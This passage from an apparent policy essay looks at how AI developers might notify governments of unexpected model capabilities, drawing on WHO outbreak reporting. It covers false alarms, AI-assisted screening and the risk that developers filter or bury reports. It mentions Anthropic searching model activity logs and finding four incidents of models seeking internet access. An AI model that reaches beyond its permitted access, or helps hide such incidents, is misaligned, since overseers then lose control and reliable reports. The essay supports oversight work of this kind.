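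Independent forecasts will miss abilities that nobody thought to ask about, such as identifying who wrote an anonymous text. For those, the rule could copy Annex 2's treatment of an unknown cause and count an ability as unexpected if no forecast or earlier evaluation mentions it. Models constantly acquire small skills, so this rule would flag many trivial ones, which the question about severity would have to filter out.

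### Sorting the false alarms

Someone has to sort the notifications that an open test produces. If dangerous capabilities are as rare among new capabilities as serious outbreaks are among clusters of illness, nearly all notifications will be false alarms, however carefully drafters word the test.

In a wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. AI can do much of this sorting, which no team of people could have finished in a few weeks.

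But the organisation whose models had misbehaved did the sorting itself, using one of those models. A government office would need its own tools, access to the underlying records and staff able to question the result. Few institutions have such staff, and governments would have to pay them through long periods without important notifications. Officials might then start to dismiss notifications, or companies might hide a damaging report among hundreds of trivial ones.

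Filtering inside the company would reduce the load, as district health officers do for a national ministry. But it would also let the developer decide which results to report, which is the most consequential decision. As a compromise, companies could log every surprising result they decide not to report, with a one-line explanation, and inspectors could check a random sample. Researchers trying to learn why states so rarely notified WHO had no such log.
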